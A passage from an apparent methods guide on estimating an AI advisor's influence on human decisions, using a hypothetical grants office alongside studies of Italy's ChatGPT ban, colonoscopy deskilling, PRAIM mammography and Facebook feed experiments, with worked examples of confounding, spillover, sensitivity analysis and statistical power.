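Wu's model relates each day's releases to the hours of outage that day and over the three days before, and adjusts for the day of the week and the month. A second version compares hours within the same day, which helps if outages tend to happen at busy times. It gave nearly the same figure, 68%, for new trading programs created during OpenAI outages. The blockchain does not record who uses which AI service, so both figures average over traders who lost their tool and traders who never used it, and the effect on actual users was probably larger.

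The rebound suggests that traders postponed some of their work. In an office, postponement can badly distort an estimate of influence. Of the 240 applications the grants office handles in a day, 80 are hard, with an approval rate of 20%, and 160 are easy, with a rate of 50%. Suppose the advisor has no influence, but during an outage caseworkers set aside half of the hard files until it returns. They approve 8 of the 40 remaining hard files and 80 of the 160 easy ones, so the approval rate among decided files is 44% instead of the usual 40%. This looks like the 4-point jump from a real loss of influence. The analyst should follow the postponed applications to their decisions, or compare all the applications that arrived on outage days with those from similar days.

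### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The longest removal of an AI tool that researchers have studied closely began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted four weeks. Several teams used difference-in-differences to compare people in Italy with people in other countries.

Their results for software developers disagree. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They found that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile released about 50% fewer pieces of software in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, and then recovered. But releases are rare, so this was a fall of only 1.2 percentage points from an average of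 2.4% of users releasing software each day. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They used over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four workdays before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall change in how many users were productive on a given day. Among less experienced users (those with accounts from 2017 or later), the share who were productive rose by about 10% in the first two business days. Project owners also accepted more of this group's suggested changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing these users down, though they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction.

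*Beyond Code (2025)* covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, for 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Italian users' productivity, measured as a count of new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Their use of programming languages new to them fell 8.4%, although that result is less certain (p < 0.1). Reviews, discussions and problem reports did not change detectably during the ban but rose 9.6% above their earlier level after it ended.

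The 6.4% fall depends on the baseline. Italian users were unusually active seven and eight weeks before the ban. Compared with the last week before the ban, the average fall is closer to 5%. Only the first and fourth weeks of the ban were clearly low. Still, a longer window suits this kind of work better than four days, because a programming task can take weeks. The papers also measure different things. A developer who writes less code each day but still writes some would lower the count in *Beyond Code* without changing Kreitmeir and Raschky's measure.

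Financial analysts allow a cleaner comparison. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same company, so both groups were reacting to the same news. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecast accuracy fell. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT caused them.

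All of these studies measure the loss of one tool while other AI tools were still available. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and Italian searches for VPN services, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban. People who got round the ban kept their access and lost only the time they spent on the workaround. If caseworkers paste applications into a personal chatbot whenever the office's advisor is down, an outage will likewise make the advisor's influence look too small.

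### Habits in a short removal

A removal shows how much people's decisions depend on having the advice now, but much less about how the advice has already changed the people themselves. In the grants office, a one-month removal would clearly show the jump from 35% to 39%, which has a standard error of about 0.8 points. To find the skilling effect, the analyst has to compare that 39% with the 40% projected from the months before the advisor. This difference is only 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.9, so a single month can't establish it.

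Removing the advisor for longer reduces the noise, but caseworkers may return to their old habits in the meantime. The first days are also unreliable because they include the disruption of losing a familiar tool. Without records from before the advisor was introduced, a removal of any length can't show whether people decide differently than they used to. The data in *Beyond Code* start in February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether Italian developers worked worse during the ban than before ChatGPT existed. When the ban began, nobody had used ChatGPT for more than about four months, which left little time for deep habits to form.

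People can also keep what they learned, as the customer-support agents seem to have done during outages.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that an advisor changes the decisions people make without it comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. After introducing it, the centres switched it on or off at random, depending on the date. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre as a phase-in period. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least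 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, this is a negative skilling effect, and it would change how to read the random comparison of AI on with AI off. In that comparison, AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points below the level before anyone had it (a difference that could be due to chance). Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomized trials may also have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

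The design is much weaker than an interrupted time series because it reduces each period to a single average, so it can't separate a sudden change from an existing trend or seasonal variation. It also has no comparison centre without AI. The comparison is especially complicated by Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors.

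The patients were also slightly younger after the introduction of AI, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. This partly answers Johan Hulleman, who studies people's reliance on AI and suspects that differences between the patients affected the result. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), he also doubts that doctors could lose in three months a skill they had built up over 26 years, and notes that nobody knows how many polyps the patients actually had.

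The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate falls back by itself. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

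Even if the fall is real, doctors may not have lost skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, suggests that they unconsciously wait for the box to appear and pay less attention. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably takes over one part. In its reply, the study team describes its work as hypothesis-generating and asks for better trials.

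Later evidence has not confirmed the fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Over 5,013 examinations, they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of cases in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. For the six experienced doctors, who were most like the Polish group, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%.

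The Norwegian trial does not clearly refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which overlaps with the Polish estimate. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other patients when they were measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the tool is gone.

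Monthly detection rates from Polish centres that had no AI would have helped to explain the fall. The suspension of screening also affected those centres, so a similar fall there would have suggested that the suspension, rather than the tool, was the cause.

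## Ruling out other explanations

Suppose the grants office finds that its approval rate has fallen from 40% to 35%. The advisor may not be the cause. Caseworkers may have consulted it mostly on weak applications, the applications may have become weaker, or something else may have changed in the same month. Other problems hide the advisor's influence, as when it spreads to people in the holdout group. Most of these problems leave traces in the log.

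### People choose when to use the advisor

PRAIM, a German study of breast cancer screening, shows how self-selected use can distort a comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests. The 119 radiologists could use either their usual software or a viewer with AI support. The AI assessed every examination and tagged the least suspicious ones as "normal". An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer to submit the report.

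During data collection, the researchers learned that the tags influenced which software radiologists chose. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and because conferences were easier when everyone had marked the images in the same software. The AI had assessed both groups, so the researchers could measure the imbalance. 59.4% of AI-supported examinations had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the others. Cancer was therefore more common among the examinations read without AI. The journal's version of the paper, *PRAIM Studie*, shows that a small difference in adoption rates, 61.7% against 66.8%, would create a 13.6% difference in cancer detection even if AI had no effect.

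To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability *p* that an examination would be AI-supported, given who read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each AI-supported examination by 1 − *p* and each other examination by *p*. Most of the weight goes to kinds of examination that radiologists often read both with and without AI support.

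| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Weighting raised the estimated gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was higher with AI before weighting and lower after it. The tags cannot explain the higher raw rate, because the AI group had more normal examinations, which should have lowered it. The radiologists who used AI most often probably recalled more women even without it.

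Also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round did not change the 17.6%. The researchers ran a placebo analysis, in which the AI could have no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a substantial bias. The weighting also relies on a simple normal-or-not tag. If radiologists moved the most suspicious of the untagged examinations to their usual software, AI would still look less effective than it was. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and helped design it and write the report.

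*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) compares non-randomized studies, including PRAIM, with three randomized or paired trials. Detection was 22% higher with AI in the non-randomized studies and 13% higher in the trials, though the trials' confidence interval was very wide. Confounding would produce this pattern, as the paper points out. However, the only randomized trial of the three found a gain of 29%, so there is little reason to think that PRAIM's estimate is too high.

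The grants office can use the same correction. In the earlier example, caseworkers opened the advisor on three quarters of the hard applications and one quarter of the easy ones, which created a false 14-point gap in approval rates. With overlap weights, the 15,000 hard applications handled with the advisor count as 15,000 × 0.25 = 3,750, and the 5,000 handled without it count as 5,000 × 0.75 = 3,750. The easy ones count as 7,500 in each group. Hard applications now make up one third of each group, both groups have an approval rate of 40%, and the gap disappears.

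Adjusting for differences between cases works only if the log records those differences. Silent recommendations, which the AI generates but staff don't see, help because they summarize much of what is in the case file. Randomizing access to the AI works better, although self-selection can return if some staff refuse to work without it.

### The cases changed

Suppose the office gives all its caseworkers the advisor on the same day, and a publicity campaign then attracts more first-time applicants. Caseworkers approve 25% of first-time applicants and 45% of returning ones. If the share of first-time applicants rises from a quarter to a half, the overall approval rate falls from 40% to 35% even if the advisor has no influence.

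In the log, the mix of first-time and returning applicants changes, but the approval rate for each group stays the same. The analyst can check this by comparing each group's approval rate across the two periods. To get one corrected figure, the analyst can reweight the later applications to match the earlier mix. Each first-time application counts 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times and each returning one counts 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times, which brings the overall approval rate back to 40%.

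Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend adjusting for features that come before the exposure and affect the exposure, the outcome or both. They exclude features that affect only the exposure, because adjusting for those can amplify the bias from a hidden confounder. An example in the grants office would be a slow internet connection that discourages some caseworkers from opening the advisor.

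An analyst can hide the advisor's influence by adjusting for something it has already changed, such as the "weak budget" label or a caseworker's earlier approval rate. Suppose the analyst compares caseworkers with and without the advisor in month 12 and subtracts each person's approval rate in month 11. The effect has grown from −2 to −5 points over the year, but the analyst will find only the last month's growth, about −0.3 points. To measure the full effect, the analyst has to subtract approval rates from before the advisor arrived.

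Some features are harder to classify. An applicant attaches equipment quotes before the advisor reads the application, but may do so because the advisor objected to missing quotes last year. Adjusting for quotes gives the advisor's effect on caseworkers who receive similar files, while an unadjusted estimate also includes its effect on what applicants submit. Inoue and colleagues note that when the order of events is unclear, researchers sometimes report results both with and without the adjustment. The office could do the same.

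### Something else changed, or the comparison did

A random holdout group protects against outside changes, such as new funding rules, as long as they affect both groups equally. It does not help when a change affects only one group, as a dispute about Facebook shows.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first around the 2020 US election, and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithm. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower among users who kept the algorithm.

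Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the "usual" algorithm was modified during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In that period Meta, which owns Facebook, made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the algorithm. The changes were temporary and aimed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation as well as the emergency version did.

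Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might have produced different results. Their comparison is still valid for the feeds people actually saw, and the objection is about whether it applies to other periods. By a rough calculation, the difference between the feeds would have been about 32% without the changes, instead of 40.9%. This assumes that the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and that people read the same amount each day, so that the average share was about 87% of its normal level.

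The 24% figure is only a guide, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Misinformation may also have surged after the election, in which case the changes reduced its share by more than 24%. The public does not know when Meta made most of the changes, so nobody outside the company can divide the experiment into periods with and without them. Guess and colleagues registered their study design in advance, but that could not protect the study from Meta's changes to the algorithm.

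Something similar could happen in the grants office if managers give the holdout group a strict checklist in month 7 to make up for the missing advisor. The holdout group's approval rate might then drop from 40% to 37% while the advised group's stays at 35%. The gap would shrink from −5 to −2 points, and an analyst might conclude that caseworkers have stopped listening to the advisor. Plotting each group separately would show that only the holdout group changed. The office should keep both groups' conditions fixed during the study or log the date of every change, so that the analyst can estimate the effect before and after each one. In a staggered rollout, a change that affects only some offices is just as harmful, because it violates the parallel-trends assumption.

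### The model was updated midway

During PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times and the AI models behind it three times. The 17.6% gain is therefore an average over several versions, and the latest version may be better or worse.

Suppose the first version of the advisor lowers the grants office's approvals by 2 points in months 1 to 6, and the second lowers them by 8 points in months 7 to 12. The average effect of −5 points describes neither version, and the increase could be mistaken for habituation. An update can change what the advisor recommends on a given file overnight, whereas habituation usually builds up gradually and leaves the recommendations unchanged. If the supplier does not announce updates, the office can check for them by running the advisor on the same 200 old applications every week and looking for a jump in the share it recommends refusing.

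The analyst should then estimate the effect of each version separately, using the holdout group's decisions from the same months. These estimates lose little precision because most of the noise comes from lasting differences between caseworkers. With 60 caseworkers in each group, the standard error is about 0.95 points for half a year, compared with 0.87 for the full year.

The estimate for the second version still includes the effect of whatever caseworkers learned from the first. The office could isolate the update's effect by giving the new version to a random half of the advised caseworkers a month before the others.

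### The advice reaches the holdout group

The advisor's influence can spill over to caseworkers in the holdout group, which usually makes the measured effect too small. These caseworkers may copy a colleague's refusal template, follow an earlier decision as a precedent or work for a manager who has adopted the advisor's standards. Mixed cases, like the shared consultations at Penda, also create spillover.

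Suppose half of the 120 caseworkers have the advisor and approve 35% of applications. The others would have approved 40% if the advisor did not exist, but spillover lowers their rate to 38%. The true effect on the advised group is −5 points, but the office measures

35 − 38 = −3 points.

Each group decides 30,000 applications a year, so the office loses 1,500 approvals in the advised group and 600 in the holdout group, or 2,100 in total. An analyst who multiplied the measured −3 points by the 30,000 advised applications would report only 900.

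A falling approval rate in the holdout group is one sign of spillover, but it could have other causes. Stronger evidence would be the advisor's typical phrases appearing in the group's refusal letters, or a larger fall among members who have many advised colleagues.

Two-stage randomization can measure spillover directly. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe its two steps: the experimenter randomly assigns each group of people a share to treat, then randomly chooses who gets the treatment within each group. According to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), researchers have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers and help with finding jobs. In the grants office, with ten caseworkers in each local office, the result might be:

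| Local offices | Caseworkers with the advisor | Approval rate with it | Approval rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | – | 40% |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 35% | 36.8% |

In the offices where half the caseworkers have the advisor, the analyst can estimate three effects. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, which reports a trial that randomized villages and then households in Honduras, defines the same three:

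- The total effect compares advised caseworkers with those in offices without the advisor: 35 − 40 = −5 points.
- The direct effect compares advised and unadvised caseworkers in the same offices: 35 − 38 = −3 points.
- The spillover effect compares unadvised caseworkers in these offices with those in offices without the advisor: 38 − 40 = −2 points.

When eight of the ten caseworkers have the advisor, those eight approve the same 35%, but the direct effect is only −1.8 points. A comparison within one office can therefore make the advisor look less influential as more people use it.

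The grants office is probably too small for this design, which makes more sense for an organization with a hundred offices. The spillover estimate compares 20 unadvised caseworkers with 40 in the offices without the advisor. If their approval rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is at least 1.6 points, so the office could not reliably distinguish a spillover effect of −2 points from zero. Liu and colleagues offer tests of whether spillover is zero for everyone, or no larger than a chosen limit, but these cannot make up for having so few offices. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) also examines the precision that two-stage designs can lose if there is no spillover.

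Two-stage designs usually assume that spillover stays within groups, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. This is reasonable for conversations between colleagues, but it fails if head office puts the advisor's wording into a template for all 12 offices. The offices without the advisor would then no longer show how caseworkers would decide if the advisor did not exist.

### The advisor changed the rules

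Comparing caseworkers who use the advisor with a holdout group in the same organization cannot detect the advisor's influence on a policy that binds everyone. Suppose managers use the advisor to draft a guideline requiring caseworkers to refuse any application without equipment quotes. The approval rate falls by 3 percentage points in both groups, so the difference between them does not change. Randomizing by office does not help, because every office follows the guideline.

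*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that randomized trials of social media work well for outcomes that concern separate individuals, but poorly for outcomes of a whole system, such as political polarization.

The grants office can still estimate the guideline's effect. It could ask caseworkers to decide a sample of old applications, randomly telling them to apply either the old guideline or the new one. If the new one lowers the approval rate by 3 percentage points, the office would approve 1,800 fewer applications a year. This test would not show whether managers would have written the same guideline without the advisor, but drafts from before they consulted it would provide some evidence. An organization could also randomly choose which guidelines managers draft with the advisor, though it would need many guidelines to learn much.

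### Placebo tests

An analyst can test a method by applying it to decisions the advisor could not have affected. If the method still detects an effect, something is wrong with it.

One option is to test a placebo date. The grants office has 24 months of data from before the advisor arrived, so the analyst can run the planned analysis on those months alone, treating month 13 as the arrival date. Repeating this for several false dates shows how large an effect can appear by accident. If the false effects range from −2 to +2 points, a real estimate of −1.5 is unconvincing even if its confidence interval excludes zero, while an estimate of −5 is much harder to dismiss.

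Another option is to check an outcome that the advisor could not affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. *Spotlight influenza* explains that the exposure must not affect this outcome, but the factors that influence both the exposure and the outcome being studied must affect it. The study, which covered older people in Finland, used hospital admissions for respiratory infections outside the flu season. A flu vaccine should not prevent those, so a lower rate among vaccinated people suggests that they were healthier to begin with.

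Ordinary adjustment often fails this test. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reviewed flu vaccine studies and found that, even after adjustment, nearly half showed a significant effect outside the flu season, when the vaccine should have had none.

In the grants office, the analyst could use the applicants' results from the year before the advisor arrived. The advisor cannot have changed those, but the quality of an applicant's organization probably affects results in both years. If, among equally difficult applications, caseworkers opened the advisor more often on those from applicants who had failed before, then the applications where they opened it differ from the rest in some way that the difficulty rating misses. Finding no such pattern would be only partly reassuring, because an applicant may have got into financial trouble since then.

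### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even after these checks, a confounder that nobody recorded could explain the result. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the confounder would have to be to do so. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) traces the approach to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and others. They asked how closely an unobserved trait would have to be linked to both smoking and lung cancer to explain the association between the two.

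Suppose that the grants office has no experiment and that caseworkers choose when to open the advisor, as in the earlier example. This time the advisor may have an influence. After adjusting for difficulty, the analyst estimates an approval rate of 35% with the advisor and 40% without it. But caseworkers sometimes hear bad news about an applicant by phone, which they do not record, and this may lead them both to open the advisor and to refuse the application. For a hidden yes-or-no confounder like this, *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children’s Educational Attainment?* uses a simple formula:

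bias = effect of the confounder on the outcome × difference in how common it is between the groups.

To explain the whole estimated effect of −0.05, bad news that lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points would have to be 25 points more common among applications where caseworkers opened the advisor, for example 35% compared with 10%. The bias would then be −0.20 × 0.25 = −0.05. If bad news lowered the chance by 40 points, a difference of 12.5 points would be enough.

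To judge whether such a confounder is plausible, the analyst can compare it with a recorded one. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) mentions several methods for doing this, and notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires a direct judgment about how large the bias could be. In the grants office, hard applications have a 30-point lower approval rate than easy ones. Hard applications make up 60% of those where caseworkers opened the advisor and 14% of the others. Not adjusting for difficulty would therefore bias the estimate by about −0.30 × 0.46, or −14 points. A hidden confounder that caused just over a third of that bias could explain the entire −5-point estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence of influence.

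Inoue and colleagues describe two measures that summarize this in one number. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When RR is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. In the grants office, the inverted ratio is 40/35 ≈ 1.14, which gives an E-value of about 1.55. If the analyst counts refusals instead of approvals, the same decisions give a ratio of 65/60 ≈ 1.08 and an E-value of about 1.38. The analyst should therefore choose the outcome before calculating the E-value.

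The robustness value measures strength as a share of variation. It is the share that a hidden confounder would have to explain in both the exposure and the outcome, after adjustment for the recorded features, to reduce the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Here f² is the variation in approvals that opening the advisor explains, divided by the variation left over. In this example f² is about 0.0022, so the robustness value is about 4.6%. Difficulty explains about 7% of the comparable variation in approvals and 23% of the variation in opening. A hidden confounder could therefore explain less of each than difficulty does and still account for the result.

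The calculation changes if whole offices choose whether to use the advisor. A confounder that is the same for everyone in an office, such as a strict manager, cannot explain why two applications in that office have different results. Strezhnev shows that the usual robustness value does not account for this and so understates how robust the estimate is. In a study of how US counties' exposure to sea-level rise affects residents' views on climate policy, the correction raised the value from 7.4% to 12.7%. With only 12 offices, however, a higher value offers little reassurance, because a few strict managers could easily account for a large share of the differences between offices.

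## How much data, time and money detection takes

Random assignment removes the problem of hidden confounders, but a small experiment can still miss a real effect. Before starting one, the grants office should calculate the design's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. If that figure is larger than any effect the office expects, a result of "no significant influence" will be very weak evidence that the advisor has no influence.

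### From standard error to sample size

In the cheapest experiment, a computer shows the advice on half of the applications. With *n* applications in each group and approval rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

Analysts usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of that threshold. For 80% of them to pass it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Writing Δ for the effect, setting it equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

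n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ².

When approval rates are near 40%, p(1 − p) is about 0.24 in each group. Detecting a 3-point effect therefore takes 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 applications per group, or 8,400 in total, which the office receives in under two months. Because the formula divides by Δ², detecting a 1-point effect would take nine times as many applications, about 75,000, which the office receives in 15 months.

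However, an experiment that randomizes applications can misstate the global effect. To measure that effect, the office has to randomize people, which takes far more data.

### Why 60,000 decisions count as far fewer

When the computer assigns whole caseworkers, the calculation has to allow for the resemblance between one person's decisions. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose a caseworker makes *m* decisions, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the caseworker's approval rate:

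(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. As Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain, the analyst multiplies the ordinary sample size by it. With m = 500 decisions a year and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11, so a group's 30,000 applications carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. With 60 caseworkers in each group, the minimum detectable effect after a year is

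2.80 × √(0.48 × 11 / 30,000) ≈ 3.7 points.

Many organizations would prefer a holdout group of only 10%, which here means 12 caseworkers. A group that small raises the minimum detectable effect to 6.2 points, and the office would miss a true 5-point effect nearly four times in ten.

These figures depend heavily on ρ, which the office can estimate from its old logs. A value of 0.02 means that caseworkers' yearly approval rates have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. The earlier examples used standard deviations of 6 points without the advisor and 3 with it. With 60 people in each group, those values would lower the minimum detectable effect to 2.4 points. But the office can't know in advance that the advisor will make its staff's approval rates more alike, so it should plan with 7.3 points. *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*,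 a protocol for a trial in Vietnam, gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range for ρ in the research literature. At 0.05, the smallest effect the office could detect would be 5.7 points.

Uneven caseloads make small effects slightly harder to detect. If caseloads average 500 applications with a standard deviation of 200, a correction in Rutterford and colleagues' review raises the design effect from 11 to 12.6 and the minimum detectable effect from 3.7 to 4.0 points.

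Waiting longer helps little. With 60 caseworkers in each group, the office could detect a difference of 5.2 points after one month and 3.7 after a year, but even unlimited applications from the same caseworkers would lower this only to 3.5. Doubling the number of caseworkers would lower the one-year figure to 2.6. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, likewise advise adding clusters (here, caseworkers) rather than enlarging them. They also recommend a small-sample correction in trials with fewer than about 40 clusters, which matters if the office randomizes its 12 local offices. If those offices' yearly approval rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the smallest difference a trial with six offices in each group could detect is about 7 points.

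### Using last year's decisions

The office can make its estimates more precise by adjusting for each caseworker's approval rate in the year before it adopted the advisor. This reduces the variance by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two years' rates.

Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for *r* when each year brings different applications:

r = [mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)] × ρc.

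ρc is the correlation between a caseworker's underlying strictness in the two years. If ρc is 0.8, *r* is 0.91 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73, and the variance falls by 53%.

| Caseworkers without the advisor | Detectable effect | With last year's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 120 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 30 of 120 | 4.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 12 of 120 | 6.2 points | 4.2 points |

With baseline data, even the 10% holdout becomes a reasonable design for detecting a 5-point effect, but caseworkers hired since the advisor arrived won't have that data.

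Technology companies call this kind of adjustment CUPED, for "Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data". It can make the estimate less precise if the analyst uses one prediction formula for everyone. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an adjustment more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and recommends fitting the relationship separately in each group. The grants office has a particular reason to do so, because if the advisor makes strict and lenient caseworkers more alike, last year's rates will predict this year's much better in the holdout group than in the advised group.

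### Why money is harder to measure than decisions

Measuring a small effect is expensive when the outcome varies widely. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments that cost advertisers $2.8 million in total. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by $0.35 per person.

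An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect that effect 74% of the time, while one with two million would usually detect it. Showing that a campaign was worth its cost is even harder. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return. The journal version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

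A 5-point change in approvals is about a tenth of the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision, while $0.35 is about a two-hundredth of the standard deviation of sales. With simple random assignment, the advertiser would therefore need nearly 500 times as many observations as the grants office. This is a good reason to measure the advisor's influence on decisions first. Later results, such as whether funded projects succeed, can stay uncertain long after the change in decisions is clear, as patient outcomes did at Penda.

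### Checking the results every month

Managers will not want to wait a year to look at the results. Suppose the advisor has no influence, but the office tests for one every month and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test gives chance another opportunity. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the resulting risk of at least one false alarm as 14% for five equally spaced tests, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. Twelve monthly tests would therefore raise a false alarm about one time in five. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, attributes the 19% to five tests, but *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives 14%.)

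These percentages hold if each test adds independent data, which is roughly true when the computer randomizes applications. If it randomizes caseworkers instead, the same people supply the data every month, so successive results tend to be similar. The risk then grows more slowly but still exceeds 5%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of planned tests. With twelve tests and a 5% threshold, each result would have to be significant at the 0.4% level. This is stricter than necessary, and it works only if the office sticks to its schedule.

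An always-valid test lets the office look whenever it likes. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe one that keeps a running measure of the evidence. If *d* is the measured difference, *V* its squared standard error and τ the typical size of effect the office expects, the measure is

Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ²d² / [2V(V + τ²)]).

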